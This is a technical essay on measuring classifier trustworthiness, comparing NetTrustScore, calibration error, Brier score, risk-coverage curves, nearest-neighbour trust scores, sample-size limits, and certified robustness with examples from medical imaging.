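In a simulation, researchers can check a trust score against the truth. The Bayes-optimal classifier outputs the true probability of each label given the full input, and no other classifier can support better decisions. Nobody has one for chest X-rays, but researchers can calculate it for data they generate themselves. Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, generated 400 datasets of 15,000 cases each and compared three classifiers: the Bayes-optimal one, one that gave wrong probabilities but ranked the cases in the same order, and one they built to be calibrated but bad for decisions.

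NetTrustScore ranked the miscalibrated classifier with the right order above the other two, including the Bayes-optimal classifier, which cannot be improved on. The straight-line formula predicts this result for any distortion that keeps the order and pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Vashistha and Farahi found that accuracy, the Brier score and calibration error were misleading too. These measures favoured the calibrated classifier, although the one with the right order supported better decisions.

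Their own proposal builds on a philosophical account of trustworthiness as competence at a specific task. They call a model $\mathcal{U}$-trustworthy if it achieves at least as much expected utility as any other model, for every utility function in a class $\mathcal{U}$, once the user has picked the best decision threshold. A utility function gives a value to each kind of right and wrong decision. For tasks where decisions are made by applying a threshold, they prove that any classifier that ranks cases in the right order qualifies, since the user can adjust the threshold to compensate for wrong probabilities. Calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for $\mathcal{U}$-trustworthiness. In the hypothetical test set with 10% prevalence, a program that gave every X-ray a 10% probability of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish patients with pneumonia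 from those without it.

They therefore recommend AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. They tried this on real data by training three models to predict from the 2019 American Housing Survey whether a household owns its home.

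| | Random forest | Logistic regression | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.785 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| NetTrustScore | 0.580 | 0.591 | 0.598 |
| Right decisions at the best threshold | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.735 |

NetTrustScore ranks the models in the reverse order of the last row. This reversal is uncertain, because the figures in that row differ by only 0.004 or 0.005 and each has an uncertainty of about 0.004. In a second experiment, which varied how heavily mistakes were penalized, the random forest did consistently better than logistic regression. The table shows more clearly that NetTrustScore separates models that are nearly tied in practice. Its scores for the first and last models differ by 0.018, with uncertainties of 0.002 or less.

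The case for AUC has limits, some of which Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge. Their theorems cover only two labels. The framework doesn't apply where someone needs the risk itself, and on real data nobody knows the AUC of the best possible classifier or can check whether a model has reached it. The central theorem also concerns classifiers that order cases perfectly. When two classifiers both make ordering mistakes, the one with the lower AUC may perform better at the threshold a particular hospital uses.

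Calibrated probabilities also make it easier to set that threshold. If missing a pneumonia is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and right decisions carry no extra reward, Vashistha and Farahi's formula puts the best threshold at 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A hospital with a calibrated classifier can use that figure directly, while one whose classifier only ranks cases has to search for a threshold on labelled examples. With a calibrated classifier, a patient with a 15% chance of pneumonia is flagged. But the expected NetTrustScore for this patient is 0.745 if the classifier answers "no pneumonia" with the calibrated confidence of 0.85, and 0.85 if it gives the same answer with a confidence of 1. The higher-scoring answer puts the patient's chance of pneumonia at zero, so the patient would not be flagged.

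### Calibration error and the Brier score

In symbols, expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in confidence group $b$, with accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}_b$. It catches the exaggeration that NetTrustScore rewards. What it misses is whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Four hypothetical classifiers, each right on 70% of cases, show the difference.

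| Classifier | NetTrustScore | Calibration error | Brier score | Errors in the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: states 0.7 for every case | 0.58 | 0 | 0.21 | 30% |
| B: states 0.9 for half the cases (90% right) and 0.5 for the rest (50% right) | 0.66 | 0 | 0.17 | 10% |
| C: same groups as B, but states 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 10% |
| D: states 1.0 for every case | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30% |

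Most users would want B, but NetTrustScore ranks it below C and D. It gives C and D the same score, even though D's confidence carries no information. Calibration error doesn't distinguish A from B. The error rate in the last column doesn't distinguish B from C, although C is much too confident. Only the Brier score ranks B alone at the top.

The Brier score manages this because it combines both properties. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, use a standard way of splitting it:

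$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability error}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Reliability error measures miscalibration, and resolution measures how far the groups differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy $a$. For B the sum is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21, and for D it is 0.09 − 0 + 0.21. A regulator would want to see the parts, because the total alone doesn't show which one caused a bad score.

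Tang and Chen's experiment shows that better calibration can come with lower resolution. They trained the same medical vision-language model in two ways, once to write its answers as text and once to return probabilities over a list of options, and tested both versions mostly on medical images. For naming the class of an image, the version that returned probabilities had a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.26 for the text version, but its resolution was slightly lower, at 0.086 against 0.094. For findings on chest X-rays, its calibration error was 0.01 against 0.30, but its resolution was only 0.010 against 0.078.

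Some of that last difference may come from the accuracy of the two versions. Resolution can never exceed $a(1-a)$, so a model that makes few errors must have low resolution. The text-writing version was also at a disadvantage on calibration because it doesn't produce probabilities over the options, and Tang and Chen had to reconstruct them from the probabilities of individual words and word fragments. They also acknowledge that the second version received more detailed training targets, so the output format can't explain all of the improvement.

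### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how well selective prediction would work. It plots the error rate among accepted answers as more are added, from most to least confident. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better.

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences, not their values. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. Its method runs a model 15 times with parts of the network randomly switched off, averages the probabilities, calibrates them and withholds answers with low confidence. On one benchmark, this cut the calibration error of the model PubMedBERT from 0.255 to 0.023, but the area under the curve worsened slightly, from 0.376 to 0.392. Plain temperature scaling cut the calibration error to 0.081 and left the area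 almost unchanged at 0.375.

After calibration, Hossain and colleagues found that the accuracy of answers accepted at a confidence threshold of 0.7 rose from 57% to 82%, largely because the model answered only 10% of the questions instead of 54%. The two risk-coverage curves are nearly the same, so the original model would have done about as well with a stricter threshold at which it also answered 10%. Calibration gave the threshold of 0.7 a more useful meaning, but Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not improve the ranking.

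The area is a flawed way to compare confidence across models because it also falls when a model makes fewer errors. A model with a 5% error rate whose confidence is pure noise has an expected area of 0.05. A model with a 30% error rate that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has almost the same area, even though its confidence would let a hospital find all its errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) therefore subtracts the lowest area possible at the model's error rate. This excess area is zero for the perfect ranking and about 0.049 for the noisy one. The paper also reports a variant that averages the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong.

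In *OmniMed-Jev*, the plain area for chest X-ray findings fell from 0.2474 to 0.0126, which Tang and Chen present as a twentyfold reduction in the error of a policy that passes uncertain cases to a clinician. The total error may have fallen that much, but this doesn't show that the second version is better at ranking its own mistakes.

Plain areas give a fair comparison of confidence measures when the measures rank the same answers. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) compares several measures this way for one vision-language model. On flower photographs, ordinary softmax confidence had an area of 0.112, and the new method, which uses an additional image encoder, lowered it to 0.101. On pet photographs, both had an area of 0.021. The areas differ far more between datasets, with softmax confidence reaching 0.577 on aircraft. Most of the gap between pets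 and aircraft reflects the model's accuracy, which was 88% on pets and only 24% on aircraft.

### The nearest-neighbour trust score

All the measures so far use the network's own confidence, and all of them need the correct answers. The nearest-neighbour trust score uses the position of a picture instead, so a hospital can calculate it for a new patient. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first remove a fraction of the training examples of each class that lie in thinly populated regions and may be outliers. For a new picture $x$, they then compute

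$$\xi(x)=\frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the closest other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}} .$$

If an X-ray is 4 units from the "pneumonia" examples and 2 from the "no pneumonia" examples, an answer of "pneumonia" scores 0.5, however confident the network is. The distance can be measured between raw pixels or between the values in one of the network's inner layers.

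Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and reasonably well-separated classes, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. They point out that agreeing with the Bayes-optimal classifier doesn't guarantee a right answer. If 60% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, the Bayes-optimal answer is "pneumonia" for all of them, which is wrong for 40%.

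The ratio also doesn't measure how unusual a picture is overall. A knee X-ray might lie 100 units from the pneumonia examples and 110 from the others. Its score for "pneumonia" would be an unremarkable 1.1, even though the picture resembles neither class.

In the paper's experiments, the score identified right and wrong answers better than the model's confidence did on five benchmark datasets with few dimensions. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images it offered "little or no improvement", and the paper describes the result on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as essentially negative. This matters here because medical images have far more dimensions than the datasets on which the score did well.

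Shin and Kim's October 2026 evaluation of newer networks supports that caution. They tested 20 ways of ranking answers on five networks and 77 altered versions of ImageNet, which included blurred pictures, drawings and deliberately difficult photographs. The table gives averages for three of the networks, and its right-hand columns show the probability that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one.

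| Network | Excess area, softmax | Excess area, nearest-neighbour | Right above wrong, softmax | Right above wrong, nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0582 | 0.0693 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0614 | 0.0627 | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0875 | 0.0896 | 0.832 | 0.807 |

Softmax confidence was better on average than the nearest-neighbour score for all three networks. Measured by excess area, the nearest-neighbour score matched or beat softmax confidence in 130 of the 385 combinations of network and altered dataset. It did so in only 17 when measured by the probability that a right answer ranks above a wrong one. In the worst case, that probability was 0.133 lower for the nearest-neighbour score than for softmax confidence.

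Distances can still add information to softmax confidence. Shin and Kim found that softmax confidence already contains most of the information about a picture's class that is in the distances. They therefore removed the main directions of variation from the network's last inner layer and used what was left to measure the distance to training pictures of the predicted class. Combined with softmax, this distance matched or improved on softmax alone in 382 of the 385 combinations, measured by excess area. But the gains are small. The probability of a right answer ranking above a wrong one rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4, and by less than 0.001 for ViT-B/16. The method also fails when a picture looks like a typical member of the wrong class, as a screen can look like a monitor.

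### Folding several measures into one number

Because each measure misses something, Hossain and colleagues tried combining them, but they now advise against it. One of their composites, the Zero-shot Trustworthiness Index, is the harmonic mean of coverage (the share of questions answered) and accuracy on those questions. By that formula, PubMedBERT at a threshold of 0.7 scores about 0.56 in its original form and 0.18 with their method added, even though the method cut the rate of confident wrong answers on high-severity questions from 5.6% to 0.3%. The index fell mainly because the model answered less often. Hossain and colleagues found that the index depended on the threshold and added little beyond the area under the risk-coverage curve, and they demoted it to a secondary description.

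They kept a second composite, the Clinical Uncertainty Score, as a supplement. It is a calibration error that gives more weight to questions where a mistake could do more harm, such as those about drug interactions. Across 739 combinations of model, method and type of question, its correlation with the rate of harmful overconfident errors was 0.88. The two quantities are partly related by construction, because both use the same severity weights. The researchers chose those weights and used keyword rules to assign questions to severity categories. Weighting errors by harm is still useful, because neither NetTrustScore nor ordinary calibration error distinguishes a dangerous mistake from a harmless one. They advise reporting calibration and selective prediction side by side, because their own method improved the first and left the second unchanged.

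### Is the score good enough for comparing networks?

Wong and colleagues recommend NetTrustScore for quick, high-level comparisons that identify candidates for closer study with the trust spectrum and trust density. A rough measure can be good enough for this purpose, which is more modest than certification. The score ranked the four ImageNet networks in the same order as accuracy did. Comparing two networks with equal accuracy is a harder test, because only their confidence can distinguish them.

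In that case, the score weights confidence on right answers by the accuracy $a$ and confidence on wrong answers by $1-a$. At 90% accuracy, a one-point increase in confidence on right answers offsets a nine-point increase on wrong ones. If the average confidence of the wrong answers rose from 0.6 to 1, the score would fall by only 0.04. So the more accurate the networks are, the less the score responds to confident errors, which were the main reason for introducing it. Hryniowski and colleagues partly avoid this by also reporting separate averages for right and wrong answers, which are more informative than the total.

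A second defence is that the formula accepts other measures of confidence. Wong and colleagues mention calibrated confidences in particular and leave testing them to future work. The mathematics is favourable here. If confidence is perfectly calibrated, an answer with confidence $c$ has an expected mark of

$$c^2+(1-c)^2=1-2c(1-c),$$

and its expected Brier score is $c(1-c)$. NetTrustScore is then 1 minus twice the Brier score and ranks networks in the same order, as classifiers A and B illustrate. For calibrated networks, the comparison is sound.

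However, someone has to establish the calibration first, and NetTrustScore can't do that. Calibrating a network can also lower its score. Correcting classifier C so that its confidences match B's reduces its NetTrustScore from 0.70 to 0.66, even though its Brier score improves from 0.255 to 0.17. If a company calibrated its network before submitting it to a regulator, the network could score lower than a competitor's uncalibrated one. The competitor wouldn't need to cheat, since ordinary training often produces overconfident networks. The nearest-neighbour score can't directly replace softmax confidence in the formula, because it can take any value from zero upwards and the formula needs a number between 0 and 1.

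Scoring a right answer $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $1-c^2$ would remove the incentive to exaggerate confidence. Scores would still run from 0 to 1, and both assumptions about the all-knowing judge would still hold. At $p=0.8$, the honest confidence of 0.8 would score 0.84 on average, while a confidence of 1 would score 0.80. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.95 to 1 would lower its score by almost 0.10, about twice as much as now. The new score is 1 minus the Brier score of the top answer, and the trust spectrum, density and matrix could all use it unchanged. It would still treat a missed pneumonia and a false alarm alike.

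## How much a test set of a given size can show

A network would get a slightly different trust score on a different set of test pictures. Even when the pictures fairly represent later patients, the number of hard cases among them depends on chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this sampling error as a range around the measured score. If many teams each drew their own test set and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

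### The margin of error on NetTrustScore

In its original form, NetTrustScore is an average of marks between 0 and 1. For $n$ independent pictures whose marks have standard deviation $s$ (a measure of how widely they spread), the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The standard deviation of marks between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when half are 0 and half are 1. With 2,500 pictures, the 95% margin of error is therefore at most 1.96 × 0.5 / 50, or about 0.02. Wong and colleagues give no intervals, but this limit is enough to check some of their comparisons.

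ResNet-50 averaged 0.776 and MobileNet-V2 averaged 0.739. These averages limit the standard deviations further, to at most 0.42 and 0.44. In the worst case for the comparison, where one network's scores rise whenever the other's fall, the margin of error on the difference would be 0.034. The actual difference of 0.037 is larger, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V1 scored 0.723 and 0.713, a difference of only 0.010. If they had been tested on separate sets of pictures, the margin of error on that difference could be as large as 0.025. But they were tested on the same pictures, so a paired analysis can subtract one network's score from the other's on each picture, which cancels the effect of pictures that are hard for both. The 0.010 gap would exceed its margin of error if these differences had a standard deviation below about 0.255, but the published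 averages aren't enough to calculate that standard deviation.

Scores for single labels are much less certain. If the 2,500 pictures covered 50 labels evenly, each trust spectrum coefficient would come from 50 pictures and have a margin of error of up to 0.14. The four networks' coefficients for "pop bottle" ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and with 50 pictures, sampling error could account for the whole range.

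The trust matrix divides the pictures even further. ResNet-50 made about 610 errors, while a matrix for 50 labels has 2,450 cells for errors, about four per error. Most would be empty, and many of the others would hold one or two pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a guaranteed margin for any marks between 0 and 1, puts the margin for two pictures at 0.96, almost the whole scale. One confident mistake is enough to give a cell one of the lowest averages in the matrix. Hryniowski and colleagues singled out pairs such as "table lamp" and "cellphone" without giving counts, so those pairs may reflect individual photographs.

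A developer who has the mark for each image can calculate an interval by bootstrap. A computer randomly draws as many images from the test set as it contains, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the percentile bootstrap interval. This also works for the version of NetTrustScore that weights every label equally, though the interval is usually wider. With 100 pneumonia images and 900 others, and marks equally spread in both groups, equal weighting makes the margin two thirds larger because the 100 pneumonia images carry half the weight.

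In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on more familiar measures. For 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks, they fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. The percentile bootstrap was the most dependable method across settings.

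A 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide typically required about 250 test cases for classification. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the separate classes, required about 1,000 for a width of 0.05. Some intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, mostly when one class was rare. No method fixed this, because a few cases can't represent a rare disease well.

### Sensitivity and the number of diseased cases

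For sensitivity, only the diseased cases count. Suppose a classifier finds 180 of 200 pneumonias. The textbook interval, named after Wald, estimates the sampling error from the observed 90%, but André and colleagues found that it performs poorly. The Wilson interval did best for accuracy on very small test sets. It contains every true rate $p$ that is compatible with the observed rate $\hat p$ in the sense that

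$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

If a classifier detects 180 of 200 pneumonia cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 85% to 93%. That result would not give a regulator 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than one pneumonia in ten. For that, the classifier would have to miss no more than 12 of the 200, an observed sensitivity of at least 94%.

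Adding healthy patients doesn't narrow this interval. Halving its width would take about 800 pneumonia cases, or 8,000 X-rays at a prevalence of 10%.

### When a test finds no errors

The Wald interval breaks down completely when a classifier makes no errors, because it then has zero width and implies certainty. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate could be without making a perfect result surprising. If the rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

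$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n} .$$

If there are no errors in 300 cases, the rule of three lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1%.

| Claim about missed pneumonias | Pneumonia cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss | X-rays needed at 10% prevalence, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 30,000 |
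| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 300,000 |

A good classifier can easily fail such a test. One that misses 1 pneumonia in 20,000, half the miss rate allowed in the last row, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a miss. A company that wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a far better classifier or a larger test that allows a few errors.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

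Aviation engineers faced this problem long before it arose for image classifiers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with a single copy of the system, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

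They also examined models that extrapolate from the errors found and fixed so far, but these didn't reduce the testing time to a practical length either. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process stored ones quickly. An X-ray classifier fits this description. At a tenth of a second per image, it could classify 30,000 stored X-rays in 50 minutes.

For medical images, the main obstacle is getting the correct answers. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than running the program. If three radiologists each spent two minutes on every image, 30,000 images would take them a total of 3,000 hours, and finding 30,000 pneumonia cases would take much longer.

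Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time $t$ after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t} .$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure. Similarly, a classifier that has given correct answers on 30,000 X-rays in a row has only an even chance of getting the next 30,000 all right.

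Despite these arguments, testing can still be useful in medicine, where the required failure rates are usually far less extreme. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that they never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although some readers had credited them with one. What a test can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can realistically collect.

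### What earlier evidence can add

Evidence from before the test can support a stronger claim. The method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) requires only a partial statement of an assessor's beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000." It takes the worst prediction from all the prior distributions (full descriptions of someone's beliefs before the test) that fit this statement.

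With that belief and 3,000 correct answers in a row, their formula gives a probability of at least 94% that the next 3,000 are also correct. An observer with no prior information would put it at 50%. But the belief alone, before any testing, guarantees at least 87%. Most of the assurance comes from the belief, so a regulator would want to know the basis for the 90%.

Salako and Muhammad mention successful use elsewhere and the quality of the development process as possible grounds for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a developer's record can be strong evidence. If all of a company's previous $n$ products met their target, and nothing else is known, the next one has probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of meeting its target. After five successes, that is about 86%, and even this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones.

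Another approach uses the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

$$\lambda=\sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i ,$$

where $\text{Op}_i$ is the share of inputs that fall in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate there. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 2% of standard X-rays and 10% of bedside ones. If bedside images make up a fifth of a hospital's X-rays, the overall error rate is 3.6%, but a test set with equal numbers of each would give 6%.

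The full method also samples new inputs inside each cell, which adds evidence without new patients, but it is hard to apply to real pictures. Zhao and colleagues used 62,500 cells for an example with only two input numbers, and an X-ray has one number for every pixel. In cells without labelled examples, they decide the correct answer by a vote among the network's own predictions, so a network that is consistently wrong there would count as right. They acknowledge that the method needs more labelled data and doesn't yet scale well.

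### 454 recordings from 18 people

All these calculations assume independent cases. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect reliability claims, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops conservative methods for handling them. In medical data, the usual cause of dependence is having several images or recordings from the same person.

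The airway study by Ainam and colleagues has 454 recordings from 18 people, about 25 each. If a network misjudges one person's technique, it will probably misjudge several of that person's recordings. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} ,$$

where $m$ is the number of recordings per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same person. With $\rho=0.1$, the 454 recordings are worth about 133 independent ones. With $\rho=0.5$, they are worth about 35.

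Adding eye-tracking data raised the network's accuracy from 89.8% to 93.2%. Even if all 454 recordings had been used for testing, the margin of error on the higher figure would be 2.3 percentage points if the recordings were independent, and 8.3 points if they were equivalent to only 35 independent ones. Ainam and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they don't say whether they kept each person's recordings together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If the same person appears in both sets, the network can score higher because it has learned that person's habits, an advantage it wouldn't have with a new trainee.

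André and colleagues warn that ignoring such groups generally makes intervals too narrow. A bootstrap can account for them by resampling people instead of recordings, although 18 people is a small sample for any method.

### Errors in the reference standard

A larger test set doesn't correct for errors in its labels. Suppose a panel of radiologists mislabels 2% of X-rays, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, the panel would label 98 ill patients and 18 healthy ones as having pneumonia. A perfect classifier would flag only the 98 ill patients among those 116, so its measured sensitivity would be 84%. A larger test set would narrow the interval around this wrong value.

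Wrong labels also distort trust scores. A correct answer that should score 0.92 scores 0.08 if the picture is mislabeled. If 2% of labels are wrong in this way, the average falls by about 0.017, nearly as much as the largest possible sampling margin for 2,500 pictures. Wrong labels can also raise the average, because a network trained on labels from the same panel may learn the panel's mistakes, which the test would then count as right answers.

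The panel's mistakes are especially serious for claims about rare failures. If a classifier errs once in 10,000 cases and the panel once in 50, the panel's mistakes outnumber the classifier's by 200 to 1. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011, arguing that doubts about the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer is correct, had become more important because faster computers had made very long tests practical.

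### Choosing the best of many models

A developer who compares many networks on one test set and reports the highest score will usually overstate that network's accuracy. Suppose 20 networks each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on 500 images. On average, the best of them will score about 83% by luck. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

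Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a major medical imaging conference in 2023. Among the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the median gain in accuracy over the next best method was 0.01, which is five images in a test set of that size. They estimated that in 86% of these papers there was more than a 5% chance that the winning method was no better than the next best, and that in 58% the chance was above 30%.

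Christodoulou and colleagues didn't have the papers' raw results, so they estimated from other data how often two models are right on the same images. A given gain is stronger evidence when the models disagree on fewer images. If two networks disagree on only five images and the new one is right on all five, a fair coin would produce that result 3% of the time. If they disagree on 25 and the new one wins 15 to 10, the gain is still five images, but a coin would do at least as well 21% of the time. The researchers' conclusion held when they assumed more or less overlap. They calculate that establishing a gain of 0.01 takes at least eight times the usual test set, or about 4,000 images.

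Reusing a test set also weakens the rule of three. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of classifying 300 cases without an error. If a company tests 20 such classifiers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes no errors is 63%. The company can avoid this by choosing its classifier on separate data and using the test set once. If it tests all 20, each needs about 600 error-free cases instead of 300 to support the same claim.

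## What mathematical guarantees for classifiers cover

A test can measure how often a classifier is right on a sample of X-rays, but it can't try every variation of even one X-ray. Proofs can cover every small variation at once, and statistical certificates can bound future errors, but both often guarantee less than "certified" suggests.

### Randomized smoothing

A tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a network change its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, protect against this by replacing the network's single answer with a vote. A computer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, and runs the network on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up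 with probability $p_B$, the smoothed classifier provably gives the same answer for every picture closer to the original than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

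With two labels, the proof works by finding the worst possible network. Changing the picture by a distance $d$ shifts its noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. The top label loses the most votes when the boundary between the two labels is straight and at right angles to that shift. In that case, its probability is still $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which in the example stays above one half until $d$ reaches 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

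A distance of 0.64 allows a change of 163 brightness levels out of 255 in one pixel, or about 5 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. Spread evenly over a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, the allowed change is less than one level per pixel, so the certificate does not cover brightening the whole X-ray by a single level.

The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a stable wrong answer also gets a certificate. If the classifier wrongly flags a healthy patient and 90% of the noisy copies get the same wrong label, the radius is again 0.64. Cohen and colleagues therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is right and certified at a given radius. They measured it on 500 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network.

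| Radius | Right, certified or not | Right and certified | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but makes the pictures harder to recognise. These percentages also have sampling error, about 4 points either way for the 49%.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for its probability. They issue a certificate only if this limit is above one half. With their settings, the chance of issuing a wrong certificate was at most 0.1%, and each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit stays below 1, by the same reasoning as the rule of three,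 so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8$\sigma$.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which decides by a vote among noisy copies of the image. A hospital that certified the smoothed classifier and then ran the original network would have no guarantee. In everyday use, a vote among 100 copies takes 0.15 seconds, and the classifier can abstain when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cause frequent abstentions with changes inside the certified radius.

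The later *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces sampling with a formula and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its certified accuracy with one kind of noise was 84.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method with that noise. This radius is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so it isn't comparable with the radii in the table. The formula treats the network as linear near each picture, an approximation that Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't need. The newer certificates are presumably only as reliable as this approximation is accurate.

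### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a property of the network itself, without random samples. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the task as proving, for a network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal X$ and a property $\psi$,

$$\forall x\in\mathcal X:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

For local robustness, $\mathcal X$ contains every picture within distance $\epsilon$ of a given X-ray, and $\psi$ requires the label to stay the same. The program searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it shows that none exists.

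The leading tools start with the range of values each pixel may take, then compute the range of every number in the next layer, and so on to the logits. If the lowest possible logit for "pneumonia" is still above the highest possible one for "no pneumonia", the proof is complete.

Simple ranges quickly become too wide because they leave out how the numbers depend on one another. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and a layer calculates $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. Both results lie between −2 and 2, so adding their ranges gives a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. The sum is actually $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Better methods avoid this by expressing the limits in terms of the original pixels.

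When the limits are still too wide, an incomplete method returns "unknown". A complete method splits the problem into cases and calculates new limits for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, and verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Complete methods therefore often run out of time.

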